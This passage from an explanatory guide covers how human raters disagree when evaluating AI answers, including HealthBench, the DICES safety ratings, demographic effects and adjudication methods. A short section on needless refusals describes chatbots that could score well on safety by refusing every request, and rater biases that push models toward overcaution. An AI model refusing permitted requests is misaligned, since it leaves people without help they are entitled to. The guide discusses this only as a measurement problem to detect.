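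*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch models to compare nine AI models with people who had rated hate speech. The AI models differed systematically from the people in severity and in how they responded to the group under attack.

Severity models are riskier for true-or-false claims. A rater who marks more claims false than her colleagues may be too strict, or she may be catching errors that they miss. The model can't distinguish these cases without known answers, and adjusting her labels towards everyone else's could hide real errors.

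### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Anyone who uses a severity score also assumes that a strict rater is strict about everything. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several kinds of unwanted variation in people's judgements. The table illustrates three with invented scores out of 10.

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average | Difference from rater 1's first scores |
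|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Level noise |
| Rater 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | Pattern noise |
| Rater 1, a month later | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Occasion noise |

Rater 2 is always two points stricter, so adding two points to her scores corrects the difference. Rater 3 has the same average as rater 1 but ranks the answers in the opposite order, so adjusting for severity can't make their scores agree. Perhaps rater 3 cares more about warnings and rater 1 about clear instructions. Rater 1 also scores the same answer differently on different occasions. This occasion noise is usually counted as part of pattern noise, and only repeat ratings can separate the two.

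In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who always sends farmers with chest pain for a heart scan because he once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer. This habit is a stable pattern, whereas diagnosing another patient with a muscle strain because his clinic is running late would be occasion noise. In one survey they reviewed, surgeons considered the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the responses changed.

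Noise affects simple judgements too. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers decide whether statements such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. The workers differed enough to change ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4%.

### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, provides a much larger set of expert judgements. Physicians read a conversation and an AI answer, then decided whether the answer met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

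The researchers first estimated how much of the variation in the labels came from each source.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Some physicians were stricter than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria were harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns reduced the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points, so differences in strictness mattered very little.

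Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. That overstates the noise, because their calculation didn't separate good answers from bad ones, which physicians should label differently. The share of disputed cases gives a rough way to separate noise from real differences between cases. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two conflicting labels have a variance of 0.5 and two matching labels have a variance of 0. With 22.5% of cases disputed, the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. So about 60% of the variation, still by far the largest part, came from physicians judging the same answer differently, and about 20% probably came from real differences between the cases.

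The researchers then looked for features of the disputed cases. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgements led to slightly more disputes. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model using simple features such as answer length could identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

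Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had already recorded the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. When the evidence is unclear, physicians can still agree that an answer is right to say so. But if a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure tablets", two physicians may imagine different tablets.

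This comparison is observational, so conversations with missing information may differ from the rest in other ways, including the criteria that physicians applied to the answers. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about a case.

The data are also limited because exactly two physicians judged about 94% of cases, leaving most disputes without a majority. The researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a benefit from matching physicians to their own fields.

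No physician judged the same case twice, so stable differences of opinion between physicians can't be separated from occasion noise, which is variation in how the same physician judges the same case at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas think occasion noise could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation. They base this on a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypical cells matched their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time.

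### Fixing the claims before removing raters

These results suggest that the charity should look for unclear claims before it looks for strict raters. Raters can't check "Take two tablets" without knowing the tablet's strength, so the charity should restore that detail if the assistant gave it. If the user left something out, the charity shouldn't add it to the question, because part of the assistant's job is to notice what is missing. The charity can instead use the rubric to tell raters what to assume, or to have them check whether the assistant asked for the information.

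Better items might help more than the 3.4% suggests. About 19% of the 8,526 cases were disputed. If missing information caused the extra disputes, and evaluators could supply all of it, that share would fall to about 13%. Even in this best case, about two-thirds of the disputes would remain.

### Training raters to follow a wrong rule

Training can also make raters agree on the wrong answer. Suppose that, under the charity's rubric, a claim is false if the official patient leaflet doesn't support it. An assistant writes that doctors sometimes prescribe amitriptyline, an antidepressant, for insomnia. This is true, but the leaflet may leave it out because regulators haven't approved this use. Two well-trained raters would then both mark the claim false. They would also pass every hidden check if the charity had used the same rule to write the answers to those checks.

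*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar mistakes in tests for AI graders. Many of the wrong labels followed the rule for building the test but missed its purpose. In one test, the answer labelled better was sometimes very short, while the other was detailed but contained an error the test's makers had inserted. The short answer could leave out so much that the flawed one was still more useful.

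The pharmacist who relabels a sample of the claims the raters labeled could catch this. She should see only the claims, not the rubric or the raters' labels, and decide whether each one is true. If her answers contradict labels that followed the rubric, the charity should change the rule and have the raters relabel every claim it affected.

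## Rating safety when people draw the line in different places

Training can teach raters to apply the same rule, but people often disagree about what a safety rule should be. Suppose a user asks one of the charity's assistants what methadone is for, and it replies, "It helps addicts stay off heroin." The claim is true, but some readers would find the word "addicts" demeaning, while others wouldn't notice it.

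If the charity asks raters whether this answer is safe, they could be answering any of three questions.

| Question | What the rater needs | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break a written rule? | The rule and training in how to apply it | Somebody made a mistake, or the rule is unclear |
| Does this rater find it harmful? | Only the rater's own view | People see it differently |
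| How likely is harm, and how severe would it be? | Knowledge of the consequences | The evidence is thin, or a rater lacks expertise |

The answer breaks a rule if the charity's policy bans the word "addict", even if no rater minds it. A patient may still find the word hurtful when the policy allows it. An addiction doctor might think the word is unlikely to put anyone off treatment but could do serious harm if it did, because people who stop taking methadone are more likely to die of an overdose. An answer can also be dangerous without offending anyone, such as one that advises taking methotrexate every day.

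Severity scores need checking too, because some raters use only the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a rater's higher scores go to items that are more likely to be violations, and whether the rater scores violations above harmless items. Nobody can observe an item's true severity, so they compare each rater with trained raters or with the rest of the crowd. A rater with an unusual but well-founded view could therefore do badly on both tests.

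### Applying a rule or reporting a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply a rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive instructions, which ask raters for their own view.

In one study, 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

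| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other about as little as people giving their own views, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Teams that give raters a one-line definition of "unsafe" may therefore be collecting personal opinions without realising it.

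A kappa of 0.20 under prescriptive instructions would mean that the raters or the guidelines needed correcting. If the instructions are descriptive, raters may simply hold different views, although some may also have misread the post. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement under descriptive instructions measures, at best, how subjective the question is.

Raters can agree on a bad rule, but writing it down lets outsiders see which view the labels follow and object to it.

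Raters also need retraining when the rules change. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human raters with three AI models that read a detailed written definition. The human raters were not unanimous about intent in 30% of conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 8% for the models. For harassment, both figures were about 4%. The models can read the latest definition every time, which is cheaper than retraining people, but all three can make the same mistake.

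### DICES: 1,340 conversations and 2.5 million ratings

Most safety projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how a population is divided. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) collected far more. They drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each sampled conversation.

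| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
| Raters per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Answers collected | 1,802,600 | 731,850 |

The total of over 2.5 million includes every answer to every question. Raters made about 115,000 judgments, each by one rater on one conversation. This gives a lot of evidence about how people differ over these 1,340 conversations, but much less about how they would differ over others.

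The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. These covered serious harm, bias, misinformation, politics and the promotion of brands or celebrities, so two raters could call the same reply unsafe for unrelated reasons.

For DICES-350, the researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104. These raters called just over 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. Google's own safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A diverse crowd is therefore not necessarily stricter than a company's specialists. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they were probably applying a policy, while many of the crowd were giving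 their own opinion.

The demographic findings depend partly on the statistic used to measure agreement. Latino raters had the highest agreement of any ethnic group by a standard reliability coefficient, but White raters had the highest by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

### The same conversations four months later

The 990 conversations were rated in two rounds, four months apart. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) report in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that each round used 96 raters and collected 40 ratings per conversation. For about a quarter of the conversations, the vote was close to even, with 15 to 25 raters on each side. An ordinary project with three raters per conversation would often miss a split like this, because three raters drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree one time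 in four.

Raters in the US agreed more with one another than with raters in India. Women also agreed closely with one another, while men's answers varied more.

Nineteen people took part in both rounds, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions could be a tiny share of a rater's answers, since the average rater answered roughly 10,000 questions per round, but one person had 3,199. Some of the disagreement between groups may therefore come from individuals who answer inconsistently.

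### What 25 and 23 raters can show

In one conversation from the DICES dataset, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 safe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 36% of White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

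The percentages represent 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. If each group were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 20% to 55% for White raters and 49% to 84% for Black raters, and the gap between the groups could be anywhere from about 5 to 55 percentage points.

The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration. Among 350 conversations, a few would probably show a gap this wide by chance even if the two groups judged everything alike. Homan and colleagues do point to an obvious reason to expect a real difference here, the generations of racist violence against Black Americans. But the answers from these 48 people don't give a reliable figure for Black or White Americans in general, or show why any of them answered as they did.

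### What a Bayesian multilevel model adds

A simple comparison of percentages can also mislead when a few raters are unusually strict. Suppose two of the ten raters in a group call almost everything unsafe. Over 350 conversations they produce 700 ratings, which can look like strong evidence about the group even though they reflect the judgment of only two people.

A multilevel model separates the group from the individual. In simplified form, it treats each rating as

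rating = α + βX + r + c + ε

α is a starting level, X records the rater's demographic groups, and β is how far each group's ratings tend to shift. r is the rater's own strictness, c is how unsafe people generally find that conversation, and ε is whatever remains. The model can also let one characteristic change the effect of another, so that the difference between women and men need not be the same in every ethnic group.

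In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with loose assumptions about which values are plausible and update them with the data to get a probability for each possible size of effect. In DICES, for example, the model gave an 89% chance that men and women differed at all, an 83% chance that the difference was big enough to matter, and a 38% chance that it was large.

Homan and colleagues fitted such models to ratings from 252 people. Race alone had no clear effect once they allowed for other characteristics, but race and gender together did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The paper's findings on age are inconsistent. One passage reports that older raters chose "safe" less often, but the discussion reports that younger raters chose "unsafe" more often.

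Only ten raters were Indigenous, too few for the model to give a precise estimate. The researchers estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so someone would need to repeat the study with many more Indigenous raters to confirm the finding.

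### How much a rater's background explains

Later studies found modest differences between groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight safety datasets, including DICES-990. Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 5% of the variation in how strict raters were. Cultural background, judged mainly by country, also accounted for about 5%, and in six of the datasets it improved predictions even after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics.

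A rater's background can matter more for particular items. The researchers sorted countries into four groups using a worldwide survey of values, then looked for items that only one group would probably consider unsafe. These items made up roughly 10% of most datasets, and a rater pool without that group would probably pass them as safe. The 10% figure is uncertain because the researchers' formula can flag an item on two "unsafe" votes out of three if the other groups clearly consider it safe. With a stricter cut-off, the share falls to about 3%.

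For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Raters said how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

On the first question, a randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure for Black and White raters was 0.57. These fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people estimated others' reactions, so the wording of the question affects how divided people look.

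Raters trained in safety policy had already labelled the same images, and they missed many that the diverse raters considered biased. They did better on explicit and violent images. The researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided the trained raters, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. The researchers also didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who applied it.

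These differences vary between studies. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had 262 people rate how offensive online comments were and found no clear difference between women's and men's ratings.

### Group averages and individual people

People in the same group also disagree with one another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 within each gender, so a rater's gender is a weak predictor of how that person will judge a given answer.

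The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as the view of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individuals' ratings. They trained AI models to predict how each of 5,002 people would label comments for toxicity, then added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This didn't improve predictions significantly, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well.

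*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) seems to contradict this. Demographic information improved its predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding people's survey answers raised this to 22%. The results probably differ because Orlikowski and colleagues' models had already learned from each person's own labels. A rater's background helps predict their ratings when nothing else is known about them, but their past labels are better evidence.

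### Disagreement that isn't about values

Some disagreements that look like differences in values come from mistakes or unclear rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed DICES-350 to look for such cases. For each rater, they trained a simple model to find which features of a conversation, such as false claims or a chatbot changing the subject, predicted an "unsafe" label. They then compared each rater's model with one trained on the experts' labels.

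They found three patterns among raters who said "unsafe" when the experts said "safe":

- Some labelled the whole conversation, so they marked a harmless reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The first group had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions would help. The other two had found gaps in the policy, which didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough. In both cases, an analyst who looked only at the votes could have mistaken the disagreement for a difference in values.

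The researchers also found that groups of raters differed. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Raters with a college education considered this unsafe, while those with less education considered it safe.

The method infers a rater's reasons from their labels, so it may produce a rule that fits the labels but isn't the one the rater had in mind. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using group patterns to predict an individual's decisions.

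### Keeping every label or choosing one

If 30% of raters call an answer unsafe, a single label of "safe" hides their objections. The full distribution of ratings shows a developer who objected, how many did, and whether they share an experience the others lack. Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups with the overall majority and found that most groups had a recognisable pattern of objections that the majority label left out.

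Keeping raters' disagreements in the data may also help in training. Ali and colleagues trained models on their ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority label. But each answer had about three ratings on average, so the model trained on every rating had about three times as much data. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from preserving disagreement.

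The case for one label is that an assistant has to either show an answer or withhold it, even when raters split 70 to 30. If it follows a single written rule, two users who ask the same question get the same treatment, and either can complain about the rule. Some questions also shouldn't depend on a vote, because a dose can be dangerous even if most raters see nothing wrong with it.

The charity can do both. It can first ask a wide range of people how they react to certain words and topics, and use the results to write its policy. It can then train raters to apply that policy, and keep their individual labels in case the policy needs revising. It shouldn't mix the two sets of ratings.

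### Choosing the pool and reporting each group

Suppose 40 people who take methadone and 160 who don't rate the answer about "addicts".

| Group | Raters | Found it demeaning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes methadone | 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Doesn't take it | 160 | 20% | 15–27% |

Overall, 28% of the raters found the answer demeaning. If the pool had equal numbers of people who do and don't take methadone, and each group's views stayed the same, the figure would be 40%. If the pool matched a public in which 1 person in 100 takes methadone, it would be about 20%. The right figure depends on whose reaction the charity wants to measure. It probably cares most about people who would ask an assistant about methadone, many of whom may be taking it.

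Stratified reporting means reporting results for each group separately. It should include each group's size and a confidence interval, as in the table. Because 16 of the 40 methadone patients didn't find the answer demeaning, the charity can't treat one patient on an advisory panel as a spokesperson for the rest.

Saakyan and colleagues advise recruiting raters by cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity. If raters haven't described their own culture, the researchers recommend using the country where each rater was born or has lived longest. Many projects can't check their coverage of these groups. The researchers' search returned 1,062 records, from which they found only eight datasets that reported both demographic and geographic details of the raters.

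Quality checks can unintentionally remove raters with unusual views. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by finding people who disagreed with others unusually often. They then inspected each case by hand, which was wise because this check also flags people whose views are rare but sincere. Hidden items with obvious answers are a safer test of attention.

Developers can't yet use an AI model to simulate the judgements of missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four fairly small models, and none reliably reproduced the judgements of all four cultural groups.

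Detailed reporting can also reveal who the raters are, because in a small study someone's age, ethnicity and job may be enough to identify them. Homan and colleagues merged their four Middle Eastern or North African raters into a category called "Other" to protect them, so they could not report separate results for that group.

### Judging needless refusals

A chatbot could do well on the DICES questions by refusing every message, as it could on the charity's count of false claims. Mishra and colleagues warn that biases in how raters use a scale can carry over into training and make a chatbot too cautious in this way. Evaluators therefore need to label needless refusals as well as harmful answers, much as they score helpfulness separately from compliance.

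To do this, raters have to judge the request as well as the reply. The charity could have one group decide whether the policy allows an assistant to answer each request, without seeing the replies. A second group could record whether each assistant answered fully, answered partly, changed the subject or refused. Suppose the first group finds 50 requests that an assistant should refuse and 150 that it should answer.

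| | Answered when it should have refused | Refused when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Assistant B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |

B made 13 mistakes and A made 35, but these totals don't show which is safer. B's extra harmful answers might be rude jokes or instructions that could get somebody killed, so the charity has to report how severe they were.

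Some requests call for more than a choice between answering and refusing. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be a parent whose child has swallowed some, or may be thinking of self-harm. A flat refusal could fail both. The policy should describe what a good reply contains, such as urging the person to get emergency help, and raters should check for that.

### Dangerous technical content

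Ordinary raters can't tell whether a technical answer would help someone cause serious harm, because an answer that sounds alarming may be too wrong to use, and a dull one may supply the step an attacker was missing. Specialists in the field are needed to judge whether the information is correct, how much it adds to what is easy to find, and what skill and equipment a person would still need.

Two specialists should make these judgements separately, for the same reasons as in any other expert review. Their work also needs stricter security than that of other raters. Evaluators should limit who sees the material, store it apart from the other labels, and publish severity scores without the answers or the specialists' explanations. An attacker could use a detailed explanation of why an answer wouldn't work to fix it.

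### Protecting raters

Safety raters may spend hours reading or looking at disturbing material. Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt, then let them choose whether to view the image or skip it. They also encouraged breaks and gave links to mental health resources. Aroyo and colleagues warned DICES raters that the conversations might be offensive and let them leave at any time.

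Letting raters skip an image or leave the study can affect the results. Those who do may be the ones the image upsets most, so the remaining ratings could make it look less harmful than it is. Evaluators should record how many people skipped each item, without asking them to explain why or cutting their pay.

Confidentiality rules can make the work harder to bear. The DICES consent form barred raters from sharing confidential information about the study with anyone for five years. A project that needs such a clause should tell raters plainly that they may talk to a doctor or counsellor about what they have seen.

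Recruiting a diverse group of raters also exposes people to attacks on their own group, which they are best placed to recognise. The charity should let patients choose which topics they rate, limit how much hostile material each person sees in a day, and recruit enough patients that nobody has to read all of it.

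## Settling disagreements and recording a final label

The charity's two raters disagreed about 20 of their 200 claims, and each of those still needs one recorded label. There is no standard way to choose it, even in medicine. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 sets of eye images that developers had used to test diagnostic AI. Twenty-nine of the sets had one person labelling them, 43 had two, and 41 had three or more. The developers didn't specify a number for the rest. When graders disagreed, some teams took a vote, some had the graders talk until they agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

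### Majority vote

In a majority vote, three or more raters label each claim separately, and the label most of them chose becomes final. Voting is inexpensive, requires no meeting and cancels out occasional slips. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

But voting catches fewer errors than a single rater would if each rater misses most of them. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters each caught about a fifth of the errors. If three such raters voted, and their misses were independent, the majority would catch about a tenth. The charity could instead mark a claim false whenever any of the three raters does. That would catch about half the errors but also produce more false alarms.

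When raters choose from more than two labels, there may be no majority. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded photographs of 1,001 eyes on a five-stage scale. If all three gave an eye different grades, the researchers dropped it from the analysis. This removes some of the hardest cases, so a system tested on the remaining eyes may look better than it is.

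*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared voting with adjudication, in which two readers grade each image and a senior reader settles their disagreements. Each method was run twice on 129 eyes, with different readers. For both methods, the two runs gave similar grades, with a weighted kappa above 0.8. Voting had the higher kappa but left 11% of the eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for adjudication.

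A vote also counts every rater equally. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that if one expert and several novices label an item, and the novices all make the same mistake, the vote produces the wrong label.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose 10% of the charity's claims are false. A pharmacist marks one claim false, and two lay raters mark it true. The charity knows from earlier tests how accurate all three raters are.

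| Rater | Sensitivity (false claims marked false) | Specificity (true claims marked true) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Each lay rater | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The majority says the claim is true. To find the chance that it is false, the charity compares two ways these three labels could have come about.

If the claim is false, the pharmacist was right and both lay raters missed the error. The chance of a claim being false and getting these labels is

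0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144

If the claim is true, the pharmacist raised a false alarm and both lay raters were right. The chance of that is

0.90 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0288

The chance that the claim is false is therefore 0.0144 ÷ (0.0144 + 0.0288), or one third, up from 10% before anyone labelled the claim.

"True" is still the more likely label, but the charity shouldn't record a statement about a medicine as true when there is a one-in-three chance that it's wrong. It should send the claim to another expert. Among 200 claims, this pattern of labels would occur about nine times, and a majority vote would record all nine claims as true even though about three would be false.

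The table shows the result for this pattern and three others.

| Pharmacist | Both lay raters | Majority label | Chance the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | 33% |
| True | False | False | 10% |
| False | False | False | 95% |
| True | True | True | 0.3% |

In the second row, most raters label the claim "false", but it is no more likely to be false than a claim nobody has rated.

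The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that for a claim of given truth or falsity, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If both lay raters relied on the same misleading web page, the second label adds no information, and the chance that the claim is false is one half instead of one third. Raykar and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it doesn't always hold. For example, nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels match more often on easy cases.

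The charity can measure its raters' accuracy by giving them claims with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without any known answers. Their original problem was that doctors make mistakes when they compile patients' records, and nobody has the true record to compare them with. For true-or-false claims, the method works like this:

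1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each claim.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity from those answers, along with the share of claims that are false.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the chance that each claim is false, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new chances as the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied the method to crowdworkers' judgements of what a word meant in a sentence, with as many as 25 labels for some sentences. The method assigned a label with high confidence to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the crowdworkers' labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators'. The method gives no weight to raters who give the same mix of labels whatever they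 are shown, but it can still use labels from a rater who is predictably too strict.

The charity can't use this method with only two raters. Their labels sort the claims into four groups (both true, both false, and the two kinds of disagreement). The size of the fourth group follows from the other three and the total, so the charity has only three numbers from which to estimate five unknowns: the share of false claims and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. With three raters it would have seven numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

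Mistakes that raters share are a bigger danger. If most raters hold the same false belief about a drug, Dawid and Skene's method will treat them as accurate and the pharmacist who disagrees as unreliable. The charity should therefore include some claims with known answers even if it uses the method for the rest.

### A third reviewer

The charity plans to have two raters label every claim and an adjudicator decide only the claims they disagree about. The adjudicator would then have to check only 20 claims instead of 200. A trial of an AI eye camera in Liberia, described in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, used the same method. Two optometrists graded each set of photographs without seeing each other's grades or the AI's, and a senior eye specialist decided when they disagreed.

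However, the adjudicator never sees a mistake that both raters made. If each rater catches 60% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss 16% of them, and those claims will stay marked true even if the adjudicator is perfect.

Breast screening shows both the value and the limits of reviewing disagreements, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway. Two radiologists read each set of images separately, and a consensus review decided whether to recall women whose images had raised concern. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 23% had been flagged by only one radiologist.

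Another 911 women developed cancer between screenings. In 81% of these cases, both radiologists had passed the images, so no disagreement had prompted a review. In another 13%, the women had been flagged but then cleared at consensus review. Some of these tumours may not have been visible at the time. Still, the charity should send its adjudicator a random sample of the claims its raters agreed on, mixed with the disputed ones.

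### Senior experts in NewsBench

A third reviewer may know no more than the first two, so some projects send difficult cases to someone more senior. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models answer questions about news and politics, was built with two tiers of experts. Tier 1 experts were senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who set the standards and ruled on hard cases. Tier 2 experts did most of the labelling. They were subject specialists, such as an investigative reporter who had covered the same beat for decades.

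The researchers first interviewed Tier 1 experts about how they judge political information and turned their answers into guidelines. Tier 2 experts practised with these guidelines, which the researchers revised until agreement stopped improving. For the final test set, at least two Tier 2 experts independently labelled each item, and a Tier 1 expert settled any disagreement.

Revising the guidelines seems to have improved agreement. When experts classified cited sources as scholarly, journalistic, commercial and so on, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. Experts who hadn't helped write the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new sources. The second result is better evidence that the rules were clear, because these experts couldn't have remembered earlier discussions.

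Agreement on the test set varied widely between tasks.

| What the experts judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 |
| Whether the answer was politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a state controlled the source | 0.69 |
| Which way a biased answer leaned | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim was true | 0.39 |

Surprisingly, experts agreed much less about whether a claim was true than about whether an answer was neutral. From the experts' recorded reasoning, the researchers found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, and few were about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amounted to "most".

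The charity would have the same problem with "most people tolerate statins well". A senior pharmacist could decide that claim, but a written definition of "most" would also settle later claims that use the word.

A Tier 1 fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that an automated grader had labelled false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the grader was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

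The 60% combines the experts' mistakes with ambiguous claims, so it isn't their error rate. The guidelines required experts to mark ambiguous claims true, so many of those labels followed the rule. The review also left out claims that both the grader and the experts had accepted, where they may have made the same mistakes.

Wilde and colleagues then used automated graders, calibrated on the experts' labels, to score four AI models as they stood in May 2026.

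| Model | Source quality (0–100) | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% |

Claude cited the best sources, but 4.3% of its claims were false, compared with 0.85% of GPT-5.5's. Claude's answers also contained more claims on average (about 17, compared with about 14), but length explains only a little of the difference in accuracy. The grader wrongly rejected some true claims, so the real error rates may be lower. Even so, an adjudicator should settle a dispute by reading what the sources say about the claim, not by checking which rater found the more respectable source.

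### Discussion to consensus

Raters can also meet and discuss a disputed item until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues tested this in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) with three retina specialists, who looked for diabetic eye disease in 1,958 photographs. The specialists first graded the photographs alone, then discussed every one on which they disagreed.

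Individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of the cases that their final agreed grades classed as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their first grades would have caught 88%. The group identified the remaining 12% only through discussion.

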